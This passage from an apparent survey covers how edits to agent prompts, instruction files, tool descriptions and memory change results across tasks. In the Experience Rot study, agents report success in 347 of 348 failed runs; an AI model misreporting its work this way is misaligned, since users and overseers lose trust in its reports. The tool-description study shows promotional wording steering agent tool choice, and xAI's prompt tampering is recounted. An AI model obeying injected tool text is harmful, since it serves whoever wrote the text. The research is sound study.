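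xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It had bypassed the company's review process for prompts, as xAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The instruction concerned one topic, but Grok had it in its prompt whatever the user asked about.

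In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and removed the line on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI later gave a different cause in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It said a July 7 update to other code had accidentally restored old instructions on how to interpret users' posts. Those instructions were live for 16 hours.

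xAI searched for the cause much as Anthropic did nine months later, by testing the prompt with parts removed. It blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The other two look harmless. Grok was to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. When the post is friendly, these instructions produce a friendly reply. But some of the posts contained extremist views, and Grok mirrored those too, according to xAI's account in NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologises For Grok's Horrific Anti-Semitic Slurs*.

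xAI said that the fault was separate from the underlying language model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, put more weight on the model's training. Hall told NPR that such models first learn from unfiltered online text, and that the prompt changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. Both could be right, since the same three lines might have done less harm in a model with different training. The published accounts give examples of bad replies but no count of them, so the size of either blast radius is unknown.

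### Controlled studies of instruction files

In the Claude Code and Grok cases, people noticed a problem and then looked for the cause. Researchers have also tested instruction files directly by giving agents the same programming tasks with and without one.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., February 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Each agent attempted every task once with no file, once with the developers' file and once with a file its own model had generated.

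| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file had a statistically significant effect on success compared with no file. Generated files also had no statistically significant effect on another 300 tasks from well-known projects. These projects already had plenty of documentation, as did many of the lesser-known ones. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the lesser-known projects, the generated files helped by 2.7% on average.

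The files had a clearer effect on cost. Generated files raised it by 20% on the well-known projects and 23% on the others, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%. The agents followed the instructions in the files, running more tests and reading more of the code. They used uv, a tool for installing software packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Removing the testing instructions from the generated files cut GPT-5.2's cost by 21% on one set of tasks and 16% on the other, with no significant change in success.

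*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) is a smaller study with newer models. It used 17 tasks from three projects, with three runs of each task in each condition. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its runs without the instruction file and 55.6% with it. Codex succeeded in 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. Khatri also examined tasks that the agents had narrowly failed, and found that none of these failures came from missing a fact that an instruction file could have supplied. In one, the agent had built the whole feature but made a logic error.

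The study is too small to rule out a useful or harmful effect on success. Khatri calculates that it would miss a true difference of 30 percentage points 43% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

In one of Khatri's projects, the file seems to have saved work. It included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the average time per task fell from 45 minutes to 34. These averages come from only five tasks, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, instruction files can save steps with a warning about slow tests or add steps with an instruction to test more. This could help explain why an earlier study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), found shorter running times with instruction files, as Khatri reports, while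 Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs.

### Whether the averages hide gains and losses

The near-zero averages in these studies could hide repairs and regressions that cancel out. With the developers' files, Qwen3-30B-Coder solved 11 more tasks than with no file and Sonnet 4.5 solved four fewer, but these differences could easily be chance, because each agent attempted each task only once per condition and each success rate has a standard error of about 4 points.

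Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code on 58 bug-fixing tasks without rules and with seven different sets of rules, most of them from public projects. With rules from the most popular projects, 18 tasks newly succeeded and 12 newly failed. Even with rules for the wrong kind of software, 15 tasks newly succeeded and 10 newly failed.

Chance can explain nearly all of these changes, although they look like large effects that mostly cancel out. To make differences easier to detect, the researchers had chosen tasks that Claude Code solved once or twice in three attempts. If such a task has a one-in-three or two-in-three chance of success, two identical runs will have different outcomes 44% of the time, so about 26 of the 58 tasks should change with no edit at all. Between 16 and 30 tasks changed with each of the seven sets of rules.

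The overall benefit that Zhang and colleagues report is doubtful for a similar reason. Claude Code scored higher with each of the seven sets of rules than without rules (50.0%), but the score without rules came from a single run. In their next experiment, three runs without rules averaged 60.3%, in the middle of the range for the seven sets (56.9% to 63.8%).

They also removed rules one at a time from a set of 18 and tested the rest on 35 tasks. The success rate fell by 20 points when "do not refactor unrelated code" was removed. The rule may really have mattered this much, since an agent that rewrites unrelated code can easily break something. But with 18 rules to test, the chance that at least one would appear this important by luck was up to one in four.

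Xu and Wu's experiment gives better evidence of uneven effects, because they knew in advance which lines were wrong. Claude Code passed the tests in every run with the outdated files. Codex failed them in 17 of its 80 runs, always after rewriting existing code, which it did in only 12 of the 40 projects. Adding the sentence about precedence therefore fixed a minority of Codex's tasks, and Claude Code had no failures to fix. A change like this would barely show up in an average over many agents and projects, most of them with accurate files.

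## Tool documentation

Like a system prompt, a tool description is usually in the agent's context for every task. The agent compares the descriptions to decide which tool to call, so rewriting one can change how often it calls the other tools.

### How an agent chooses between tools

An agent normally sees a tool's name, description and parameters (the inputs it accepts), but can't inspect its code. Suppose the office agent has one tool that refunds a customer's card and another that adds credit to the customer's account. A customer writes, "You charged me twice for Saturday." Either tool seems to fit, but the company wants the agent to refund double charges.

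Many agents get their tools from outside developers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, describe the choice between such tools with a formula that economists use for consumers' choices. Each tool has a score, which depends on its text and its place in the list. If two tools have scores a and b, the agent picks the first with probability

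e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The model doesn't calculate these scores itself. Researchers estimate them from the choices it makes.

Suppose the refund tool scores 2 for a customer's message and the credit tool scores 0, so the agent picks the refund tool 88% of the time. If a developer rewrites the credit tool's description as "Compensates customers for billing problems" and its score rises to 1.5, the agent picks the refund tool only 62% of the time, although nobody edited that tool. For a customer who asks for "the money back on my card", the refund tool might score 7, and the same rewrite would lower the refund tool's share only from 99.9% to 99.6%. The blast radius of the rewrite is therefore mostly requests where the two tools have similar scores.

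Adding a single sentence to a tool's description can greatly change how often a model chooses that tool. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 pairs of identical tools. To one description in each pair, they added a claim that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and an instruction to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of the test cases and the other tool in 10.5%.

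Newer models also respond to details that a developer might consider cosmetic. Li and colleagues tested five models in August and September 2026. When two e-mail tools differed only in whether the address field was called "to" or "recipient_id", the models picked the tool with "recipient_id" in 1% to 10% of trials. When that field was called "receiver" instead, they picked the tool in 35% to 51% of trials. The gap disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of the field, so the likely reason is that "recipient_id" suggests an identification number rather than an address.

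A developer can also change an agent's choices just by reordering its tools. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, all five models picked the one listed first in at least 92% of trials. A clear requirement overrides the effect of order. When the user asked to copy in a second person and only one tool could do it, every model chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. The models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them more dependent on order and names than a typical agent.

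It is harder to predict which tool gains from an edit. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) scrambled the description of the most popular tool in groups of five equivalent ones. On average, this moved about 42% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices to a different tool, but the effect varied widely between groups. The best predictor of how often models chose a tool was how closely its description matched the user's request, but together, all the features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation.

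Adding a tool also changes the comparison. In *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne use the title term for cases where an otherwise reasonable tool makes an agent worse at whole tasks.

### Calls to the wrong tool in SPRING-5

In most of these experiments, either tool could do the job, but *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) tests descriptions on tasks that have a correct tool and a correct answer. Its 344 tasks fall into 20 families, each built around one tool that follows a rule a competent engineer would not guess, for example about units or access rights. Huang wrote two descriptions of each tool by hand, an honest one that states the rule and a degraded one with a single defect that hides it. Automatic methods can rewrite the degraded description using half of the tasks, and the agent then attempts the other half.

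The score is the number of tool calls the agent makes divided by the number a correct solution needs. A wrong answer counts as 25 calls, the most an agent may make, so the score mainly reflects how many tasks fail. With the degraded descriptions, the weaker of two OpenAI models scored 13 to 14 times the ideal. The best automatic method that did not require knowing which answers were correct closed about a third of the gap. It read the records of all the training tasks and rewrote each description once.

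These tests gave the agent one tool at a time. Huang repeated some of them with five or ten tools in the context to see whether the agent would call the wrong one. It never did in 2,064 sessions with the degraded or honest descriptions. With machine-written descriptions, 27 of 1,612 calls (1.7%) went to the wrong tool. All 27 occurred in tasks for a tool that searches a regional document index, and each time the agent called capability_probe instead. Huang had built these two tools as a matched pair, so they were the most similar in the benchmark.

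The degraded description was "Search the regional document index for a region." The rewrite added "The specified region must be entitled for the current principal", where the principal is whoever makes the request, and a warning that the tool rejects other regions. The additions are accurate and supply the missing rule, but they also introduced permissions vocabulary, which according to Huang led the agent to the similar tool.

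The effect was rare across the benchmark but may have been common for this one tool. If each set of 400 calls was spread evenly over the 20 families, each family had about 20 calls, so ten or eleven wrong calls would be about half of those made for the regional index.

Similar tools are more common in real collections than in SPRING-5, where Huang deliberately kept the other tools dissimilar. *JTPRO* (2026) examined a set of 500 tools and found 109 with confusingly similar names, which fell into 37 groups. Automatically editing the tool descriptions and the agent's instructions together made the descriptions more distinct in only 6 of those groups.

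Huang also rewrote tool descriptions in an existing benchmark that includes deliberate near-duplicates. For one tool, a rewrite that read better on its own reduced the share of requests that went to the correct tool from 100% to 87.5%. Each tool had only about 16 test requests on average, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Missing facts and silent failures

Deleting a fact can do much more damage than adding a distracting one. In a simulated shop, the description of an order lookup tool included a warning that order numbers begin with "#". When Huang removed the warning and its example, the call count for the tool's tasks rose from the ideal to 17.4 times the ideal. Because a wrong answer counts as 25 calls, most of the tasks probably failed. Of the seven tool families in the shop, this was the only one that got worse when Huang removed text its maintainers had written.

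Some missing facts lead to mistakes that produce no error message. For example, if a developer shortens the description of the office's sales tool and deletes a note that its totals exclude refunds, the tool still returns a plausible number, and the agent puts it in the Monday report. Huang calls a wrong answer that involves no rejected call, refusal or retry a silent failure. With the degraded descriptions, 54% of the weaker model's 1,597 wrong answers were silent, as were 50% of the stronger model's 303.

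It is also hard to predict which defects will be silent. Huang expected silent failures from 13 of the 20 tools, but six of these mostly produced visible signs of trouble, while four of the other seven mostly failed silently. A company that searches its logs for errors to find regressions would miss about half of these wrong answers and could not easily guess where they are.

Measured costs vary even when nobody edits a description. Huang compared repeated evaluations of identical text and found that, in 95% of comparisons, one cost was between 0.64 and 1.56 times the other for the weaker model, and between 0.71 and 1.41 times for the stronger model. In about one comparison in eight, the weaker model's measured cost fell by at least 10% without any edit. The effect of deleting the "#" sentence far exceeds this variation, but a rewrite that raised a tool's cost by 30% could easily go unnoticed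 in a single comparison.

### The size of an edit and the damage it does

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) compared tool edits of different sizes. They made 67 edits to the tools for 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and measured the effect on Hunyuan-3-High, a model from the Chinese company Tencent.

| Edit, from smallest to largest | Number of edits | Fall in success rate |
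|---|---|---|
| Replace a description | 19 | 21.1 points |
| Change the permitted values of an input | 6 | 16.7 points |
| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 points |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points |

Replacing a description did the most harm, although it was the smallest kind of edit. But the 21.1-point fall is a net loss of only four tasks, and each of the other falls is a net loss of one. Hunyuan-3-High had solved 16 of the 25 tasks before any edit, and it attempted each version once, so chance may explain much of the difference. Xu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the four kinds of edit also involved different tasks.

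They suggest a plausible reason for the pattern. The new descriptions were false; one claimed that a file-reading tool could open only certain types of file. A tool with a false description still works when the agent calls it, so no error reveals the mistake. A missing tool is easier to notice, and the researchers made sure that every task could still be solved without it. When the agent succeeded despite a false description, it used about 98,000 more tokens (short pieces of text) on average than in successful runs with the original tools.

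Agents rarely notice such problems. Xu and colleagues read the records of 30 failed runs by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The runs covered 13 tasks, all of which the model had solved before an edit to its tools, instructions or other inputs. In 27 of the runs, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong.

These results apply most directly to descriptions that are wrong or outdated. An accurate rewording may do much less harm. Even a correct description helps only if the agent follows it, and outdated notes from earlier tasks can override it.

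### Using regressions to guide the next rewrite

Automatic methods can look for the tasks that a new tool description breaks and use them to write a better description. *DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works on one tool at a time.

1. The software runs the agent on queries that require the tool, and records which succeed and which fail.
2. A language model diagnoses the failures, decides what information to add, remove or reword, and writes a new description.
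3. The software runs the agent again and collects the queries that succeeded with the original description but fail with the new one.
4. A language model studies these regressions and the other results, and writes notes on which changes helped and which did damage.
5. The next rewrite uses the notes and the remaining failures, but starts again from the original description so that errors don't build up.

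The system also uses the notes when it rewrites the descriptions of other tools for the same kind of work. After five rounds, it picks the version with the highest success rate on a separate set of queries, as long as that rate is no lower than the original's. This rule, like the one in *Self-Harness*, can accept a description that breaks some queries. On 829 held-out queries for 74 tools, the new descriptions raised success rates by an average of 96% relative to the originals.

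DocsChisel checks for regressions only on queries that require the tool whose documentation it edited. If it rewrote the documentation for the office's credit tool, it would rerun the requests for credit but not the message from the customer whom the office charged twice, because that message requires the refund tool. The held-out test covers all the tools and would include such cases, but DocsChisel uses it only for the final evaluation.

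A description that suits one model may also be worse for another. Lu and colleagues added or removed 17 kinds of information one at a time, and 12 of these changes raised the success rate for some models and lowered it for others. For example, removing the labels that mark inputs as optional made GPT-4o and GLM-5 do worse but improved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 7.5 percentage points. On average, a single change moved the success rate up or down by 6.34 points. Part of this must be chance, since the average size of the movements would be above zero even if the changes had no effect.

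### Changing the tool's code

A developer who controls a tool can change its behavior instead of its description. In *AT-AT*, a system by Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) at Netflix, a coding agent reads records of past tasks and edits both descriptions and code. The researchers tested it with simulated customers in three industries and ran each held-out task 30 times.

| Industry | Original tools | Edited descriptions only | Edited descriptions and code |
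|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 51.3% | 59.2% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Telecom | 29.5% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

Only the 7-point gain in telecom was statistically significant. Editing descriptions alone had no significant effect in any industry. An adapted version of DRAFT, an earlier method that rewrites only descriptions, significantly lowered success in telecom, from 29.5% to 25.6%.

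The comparison between the last two columns has some weaknesses. The version limited to descriptions had to open the records of past tasks as files, while the full version also received excerpts in its first prompt. Ravichandran and colleagues also tested only one set of edits from each version, so one set may have done well by chance.

One airline task shows why code can help where a description can't. A customer claimed to have booked a flight 10 hours earlier and demanded a full refund, which the airline allows within 24 hours of booking. The original tool returned only the booking date, and the agent accepted the claim and canceled the flight. The edited tool also calculated that the booking was about 321 hours old and returned a field showing that the 24 hours had passed. With this output, the agent refused the refund. A longer description could have reminded the agent to check the date,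 but the agent would still have had to calculate the booking's age correctly.

Changes to code can also have a smaller blast radius within one agent, because the agent reads a tool's output only in tasks where it calls the tool. If the office's refund tool starts returning the age of each order, bookings will not change unless the agent calls that tool while making a booking. This advantage disappears when the edit adds a new tool, because the agent reads the new tool's description even in tasks where it doesn't call the tool. In telecom, AT-AT added a tool that finds a customer's phone line from its number, which prevented some mix-ups between lines but also gave the agent one more tool to choose from.

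But other agents and ordinary programs may call the same tool, and a change to its output affects them all. An edit based on one agent's mistakes may not help the rest. Ravichandran and colleagues had AT-AT learn from five agent models and tested the new tools on all five. Average success changed by less than 3 points in each industry, and none of the changes was significant.

They also edited the descriptions of three collections of tools that Netflix uses internally. With one collection, the agent passed 8 of 11 held-out tasks, up from 6. With another, which searches internal documents, it made 133 tool calls instead of 176 and still passed 8 of 10 tasks, but its separate score for answer quality fell from 88% to 80%. With so few tasks, that drop may be due to chance, but the pass rate and the number of tool calls alone would not have revealed it.

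## Memory files, playbooks and environment manuals

An agent adds to its memory during ordinary work, so its notes change far more often than its system prompt or tool descriptions. Most notes enter the context only when a task retrieves them, but this doesn't fully isolate tasks from changes to memory. Context space is limited, so one note can displace another, and every task relies on the same search settings and the same instructions for using the results.

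A memory edit can break other tasks by changing which notes the agent retrieves, or by changing how it uses notes it would have retrieved anyway. Suppose the office agent looks up the five notes that best match each message. After a dispute, it saves several new notes about Mr Lind's refunds, and the note that he prefers mornings drops to sixth place. The next time he asks for an appointment, the agent offers him a 4 p.m. slot. If the manager instead adds the instruction "Rely only on what the customer says in this conversation", the agent still retrieves the note about mornings but ignores it.

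### Missing notes and ignored notes

Fang and colleagues, who measured no-edit flips in self-editing memory systems, also traced how edits broke correct answers. These systems extract notes from long conversations, retrieve the notes that match a question, and generate an answer. In three of the editing loops, edits turned 499 correct answers into wrong ones. In 427 of these cases, the edit had changed the text that the system retrieved for the question.

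That share alone is weak evidence, because the edits changed the retrieved text for most questions. But the rate of broken answers was several times as high when the retrieved text changed as when it stayed the same. When it stayed the same, the rate was about as high as in an unedited system.

One edit changed how a system planned its searches. Before the edit, the system correctly answered "Canada" when asked "Which country was Evan visiting in May 2023?", based on a note about a road trip to Jasper. After the edit, this note no longer reached the context, and the system replied that it didn't have enough information. The edit fixed 6 answers and broke 21, and in 15 of those 21 the relevant note was no longer in the context.

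Two other edits rewrote the instructions for generating answers. They left the retrieved text unchanged for every question but still lost 12.5% of the correct answers. After an edit of this kind, a system refused to answer which company had probably signed an endorsement deal with a man called John. It had previously answered "Under Armour", and the note supporting that answer was still in its context.

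Edits still caused this damage even when they targeted the right problem. To trace each failure, Fang and colleagues first reran the question to rule out chance failures, then gave the model the passages that contain the answer. If it still failed, they ruled out the memory as the cause. They attributed the remaining failures to extraction, retrieval or answer generation, depending on where the evidence was lost.

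Well-aimed edits, meaning those to the stage with the most failures, repaired 34% to 41% of all failures, depending on the loop, while other edits repaired 8% to 20%. Of the 38 well-aimed edits, 24 raised the score by more than its usual variation, compared with only 1 of the 46 others. But in two of the three loops, both groups of edits broke between 3.6% and 5.7% of the correct answers. In the third loop, the well-aimed edits broke 7% and the others 16%, but that loop had only four other edits. Fang and colleagues say the regressions happen largely because even a well-aimed edit changes a component that every question uses.

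### Why later edits stop helping

Fang and colleagues combine these effects in a formula for the change in accuracy after an edit:

net change ≈ (1 − p)φr − ph + chance flips

- p is the share of questions that the system answers correctly before the edit.
- φ is the share of its failures that the edit targets.
- r is the share of the targeted failures that the edit repairs.
- h is the share of correct answers that the edit breaks.

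The last term is the difference between wrong answers that turn right by chance and right answers that turn wrong by chance.

Suppose a system answers 300 of 400 questions correctly (p = 0.75). An edit repairs 35% of the failures it targets and breaks 5% of the correct answers. If it targets 60 of the 100 failures (φ = 0.6), it repairs 21 answers and breaks 15, and accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. If it targets only 30 (φ = 0.3), it repairs 10 or 11 and still breaks 15, so accuracy falls by 1.1 points. With these values, an edit has to target at least 43% of the failures to break even.

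Early edits repair the easiest failures. At the start, retrieval caused three quarters of the failures that Fang and colleagues could trace to a stage. By the final versions, retrieval failures had fallen by at least half in two loops and by a third in another, while extraction and answer-generation failures had hardly changed. Higher accuracy also makes further gains harder, because there are fewer failures to repair and more correct answers to break. If p rises to 0.85 in the example and φ stays at 0.6, the same edit loses 1.1 points.

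Edits bring smaller gains as a run goes on, but the damage doesn't shrink with them, because late edits still change shared components. Fang and colleagues compared six loops on three sets of questions. In 16 of the 18 combinations, edits from the second half of a run broke at least as many answers as they repaired. These counts include answers that changed by chance, so the edits caused only part of the damage.

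The formula is better for reasoning about an edit than for predicting its result, because nobody knows r and h beforehand. φ is also easy to overestimate. In MemPro, one of the loops, only 26% to 40% of the initial failures came from a stage of the memory system. The rest were mostly chance failures or questions that the model got wrong even when it had the evidence, but the loop treated all of them as problems to repair.

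### Rewriting a playbook after one failure

When an agent reads its whole playbook instead of retrieving parts of it, an edit can remove a note from the context only by deleting it. But a model that rewrites the whole playbook to fix one problem may drop or alter lines that other tasks need.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) measured the effect of such rewrites. A small model, Qwen3-4B, followed a three-line playbook and answered 143 of 180 reasoning questions correctly. The model was then shown one of its failures, chosen at random, and the correct answer, and it rewrote the playbook. Repeating this step produced 27 usable playbooks. With these, the model on average corrected 28% of its 37 failures but got 31% of the 143 previously correct answers wrong, so accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Only four of the new playbooks were better than the original.

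The rewrites fixed the failure that prompted them in 14 of 27 cases (52%), compared with 27% for the other failures. Much of the damage came from changes to an unrelated instruction in the original playbook, which told the model to keep its reasoning short and to finish with a line that begins "Answer:". Two thirds of the rewrites changed this instruction. Accuracy fell by 26 points when it changed and by 4.9 points when it stayed. Among the broken answers, 30% reached the length limit before the model gave an answer, and another 28% had the wrong format or no answer line.

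Strict marking accounts for about half of the loss. When the model had more room to finish and the format was read more leniently, the average fall was 9.8 points. In a second experiment, Rong He kept the format instruction outside the text the model could edit. Qwen3-4B's rewrites turned only 5% to 7% of the correct answers wrong, and rewrites of the sound playbook lowered average accuracy by at most one point. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the questions and the playbook's layout, so protecting the format instruction may not explain the whole improvement.

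Rewrites did better when the playbook contained a real mistake. In the first experiment, another version of the playbook had instructions to round results to the nearest ten and write counts in words, which caused many failures. Rewriting this version raised accuracy by an average of 5.4 points. On average, the rewrites fixed a quarter of the 84 questions the model had got wrong and caused it to fail 11% of the 96 it had got right. In the formula, φ is large when many failures have one cause that an edit can remove.

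#### Moving a playbook to other tasks

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, tested whether a playbook helps on tasks unlike those it came from. They used ACE, the method from *Agentic Context Engineering*, to write a playbook from 89 command-line tasks, then gave it to the agent for 500 bug-fixing tasks. The agent solved 74.6% with the playbook and 75.2% without it, a difference of three tasks that could easily be chance. The playbook hadn't helped on the command-line tasks either, where the agent solved 68.9% with it and 69.7% without, so the comparison is a poor test of whether useful lessons become harmful elsewhere. The playbook had a clearer effect on token use. The agent used 29% more tokens with it on the bug-fixing tasks, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the playbook being in the prompt at every step.

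Their own method produced a memory file of 12 lessons, which raised success on the command-line tasks from 69.7% to 75.3%. Success rose from 51.7% to 63.3% on the 30 hard tasks. It fell from 87.5% to 50% on the easy tasks, apparently because the lessons made the agent recheck work that was already right, but there were only four easy tasks, so the size of that fall is unreliable.

### Notes that do not fit the next task

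An accurate note can still mislead an agent that applies it in the wrong place. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with real software projects. A coding agent works through earlier tasks from a project in chronological order while a memory system saves notes. The researchers then freeze the notes and give the agent a later task from the same project. They tested five memory systems with Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

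On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, notes from related tasks raised the average success rate from 35.3% to 39.9%. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, success was 94.0% without memory and 94.9% with these notes. When the history also contained unrelated tasks, the notes rescued about as many tasks as before but harmed more. The share of tasks harmed rose in both groups, from 7.1% to 8.0% in the harder one and from 2.5% to 3.7% in the easier one, where average success fell to 93.5%. Differences this small may be due to chance.

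To separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation, Chen and colleagues read the records of failures on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. They found 115 failures in which a note had visibly shaped the wrong decision. The agent ran these tasks 3,420 times with memory (five memory systems, three kinds of history and three runs each), so memory caused a failure in about 3% of runs. The failures fall into four kinds, which can overlap.

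| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | An equivalent in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility mismatch | The note relies on an assumption that doesn't hold for the new task | The agent tries to refund a cash payment to a card because the last customer paid by card |
| Misapplied transfer | The agent applies an old solution to the wrong part of the task | A customer got the wrong time in an e-mail, and the agent "corrects" the calendar |
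| Scope expansion | The agent extends an old solution beyond what the task needs | A customer asks to move one appointment, and the agent moves all of them |
| Failure to revise | The agent keeps following the note despite evidence against it | Mr Lind says he now works mornings, and the agent keeps offering them |

Misapplied transfer was the most common kind with every type of history. It often occurred even after the agent had found the right files. Compatibility mismatch was most frequent when the history contained only related tasks. A closely related task can still differ in one assumption, and the agents tended to reuse the old solution without checking.

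#### One user's clarification and another user's answer

When several people share an agent, a remark that was right for one of them can change the results the others get. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about hospital records. One user asks about "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months, and the agent saves the exchange. Another user later asks the same question but means the calendar year. The agent applies the saved definition without mentioning it and gives a wrong answer, although it had answered the question correctly before the clarification.

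Yang and colleagues wrote a set of such conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. Some changed the meaning of a term, as in this example. Others changed how the agent processed data, for instance by rounding costs to whole numbers. Still others changed the agent's procedure, for instance by having it count each patient once when the next user wanted every occurrence counted. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had solved without the convention.

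The conventions changed the output in 57% to 71% of the runs, depending on the dataset. These rates are high partly because Yang and colleagues chose tasks where an agent might wrongly apply a convention. The rates measure how readily an agent reuses a local rule, but not how often this happens in a typical office.

The researchers also had a model remove personal preferences and local definitions from each exchange before saving it. This reduced the rate from 57% to 6% in a shared chat workspace, but only from 71% to 33% for one hospital database. That system's memory also contained program code from earlier answers, and cleaning the text did not reliably remove a convention from the code.

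### Notes that go out of date

A correct note can become wrong without anyone editing it. If a developer changes a tool, the agent's notes still describe the old version, so the blast radius of the change includes tasks in which the agent relies on those notes.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with six models and three small services: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. In one test, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field to "guests". When the agent schedules another meeting, it has the new tool definition in its context but still writes "attendees". The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting without participants. The agent tells the user it has scheduled the meeting.

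The table gives success rates on the later task. Complete documentation explained every field and value, while incomplete documentation gave only the permitted range of a number, such as 1 to 4 for priority, without explaining what the values meant.

| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task on the current version | Earlier task on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
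| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Experience helped agents while it was still valid, especially when the documentation left something out. But it also made them mostly stop checking the documentation. After one successful task, they searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not the tool had changed. When the documentation was complete, they reported success in 347 of the 348 runs that failed.

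In these tests, the earlier task was still part of the conversation. Xu and colleagues also had agents store their experience in a memory file, as searchable notes or as a skill, and gave them final tasks that required it. Success was 20 to 30 points lower when the experience came from the old version rather than the current one. The loss in a conversation was 53 points. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files contained the outdated field or value.

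The effect of correct documentation depended heavily on where the agent read it. When agents had outdated experience and could find complete documentation with one search, they succeeded about 46% of the time. Success rose to only 54–55% when the documentation was in the system prompt or the tool description, but to 99% when it was attached to the task message. Placement also mattered for an instruction to read the documentation, which raised success to 99% in the task message but lowered it to 29% in the system prompt, because the agents obeyed it during the earlier task and then ignored it.

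A developer who corrects a tool description may therefore fix only some of the tasks, because the agent's own record of what worked can override the correction. Attaching documentation to the task message is more effective, but the documentation must contain the answer. Telling agents to read incomplete documentation left success at 25%. Telling them to look up the stored result after each change raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice the usual number of model calls.

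The study used artificial services, and each change affected one detail without producing an error message. A real service that rejects outdated requests would at least alert the agent to the problem.

### Environment manuals

A single entry in an environment manual can affect many tasks. In *AutoManual* (2024), one agent attempts household tasks in a simulated home by writing short programs. Another agent reads the record of each attempt. If something went wrong, it decides whether the rules were missing or mistaken, or whether the first agent failed to follow them. It then adds or rewrites rules. Each rule begins with the situations it applies to and includes an example. When the list grows too long, a separate agent merges overlapping rules. With GPT-4-turbo, the system learned from 36 tasks and then succeeded at 97.4% of 134 new ones.

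*EvoBelief* (2026) describes a memory entry that spread to other tasks. An agent in a simulated home learned from a task with bread that it could cool an object only while holding it and standing at the open fridge. A task with lettuce supported the rule. When the agent later had to cool a mug, it used the rule to add the missing walk to the fridge and completed the task. A mistaken rule could have spread to the mug task in the same way.

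Agents can also use manuals written for people. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, split the manuals of six programs into sections. For each task, their system retrieves the sections closest to it in meaning, and a model turns them into a plan for the agent. On spreadsheet tasks, this raised a small model's success rate from 14.5% to 25.5%, although the second figure comes from a single run. Training the model on exercises generated from the manual raised the rate further, to 34.0%.

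Part of the gain may come from having a plan at all. In one example, the agent used up its 50 steps without a plan, but needed only seven with a plan written without the manual and five with a plan written with it. Yoon and colleagues also note that a manual may describe a different version of the program from the one installed. Because their system ranks sections by similarity, rewriting one section could push another out of the results, as happened with the note about Jasper.

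No published study appears to have measured how one edit to a written manual changes results across many tasks. The closest experiments either remove far more than one entry or edit something other than text. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) reports that deleting an agent's entire store of learned rules about hidden side effects lowered the main success measure from 75% to 40%. Because all the rules were deleted at once, the experiment doesn't show how many tasks depended on any one of them.

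*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does make single edits. For example, when its agent repeatedly tried to put an object into a closed cabinet, the system could add a rule to open the cabinet first. It keeps such a rule only if the agent does better with closed cabinets and no worse on a set of protected tasks, such as using open cabinets. But ordinary software executes these formal rules without a language model, so their side effects may differ from those of a sentence that a model has to interpret.

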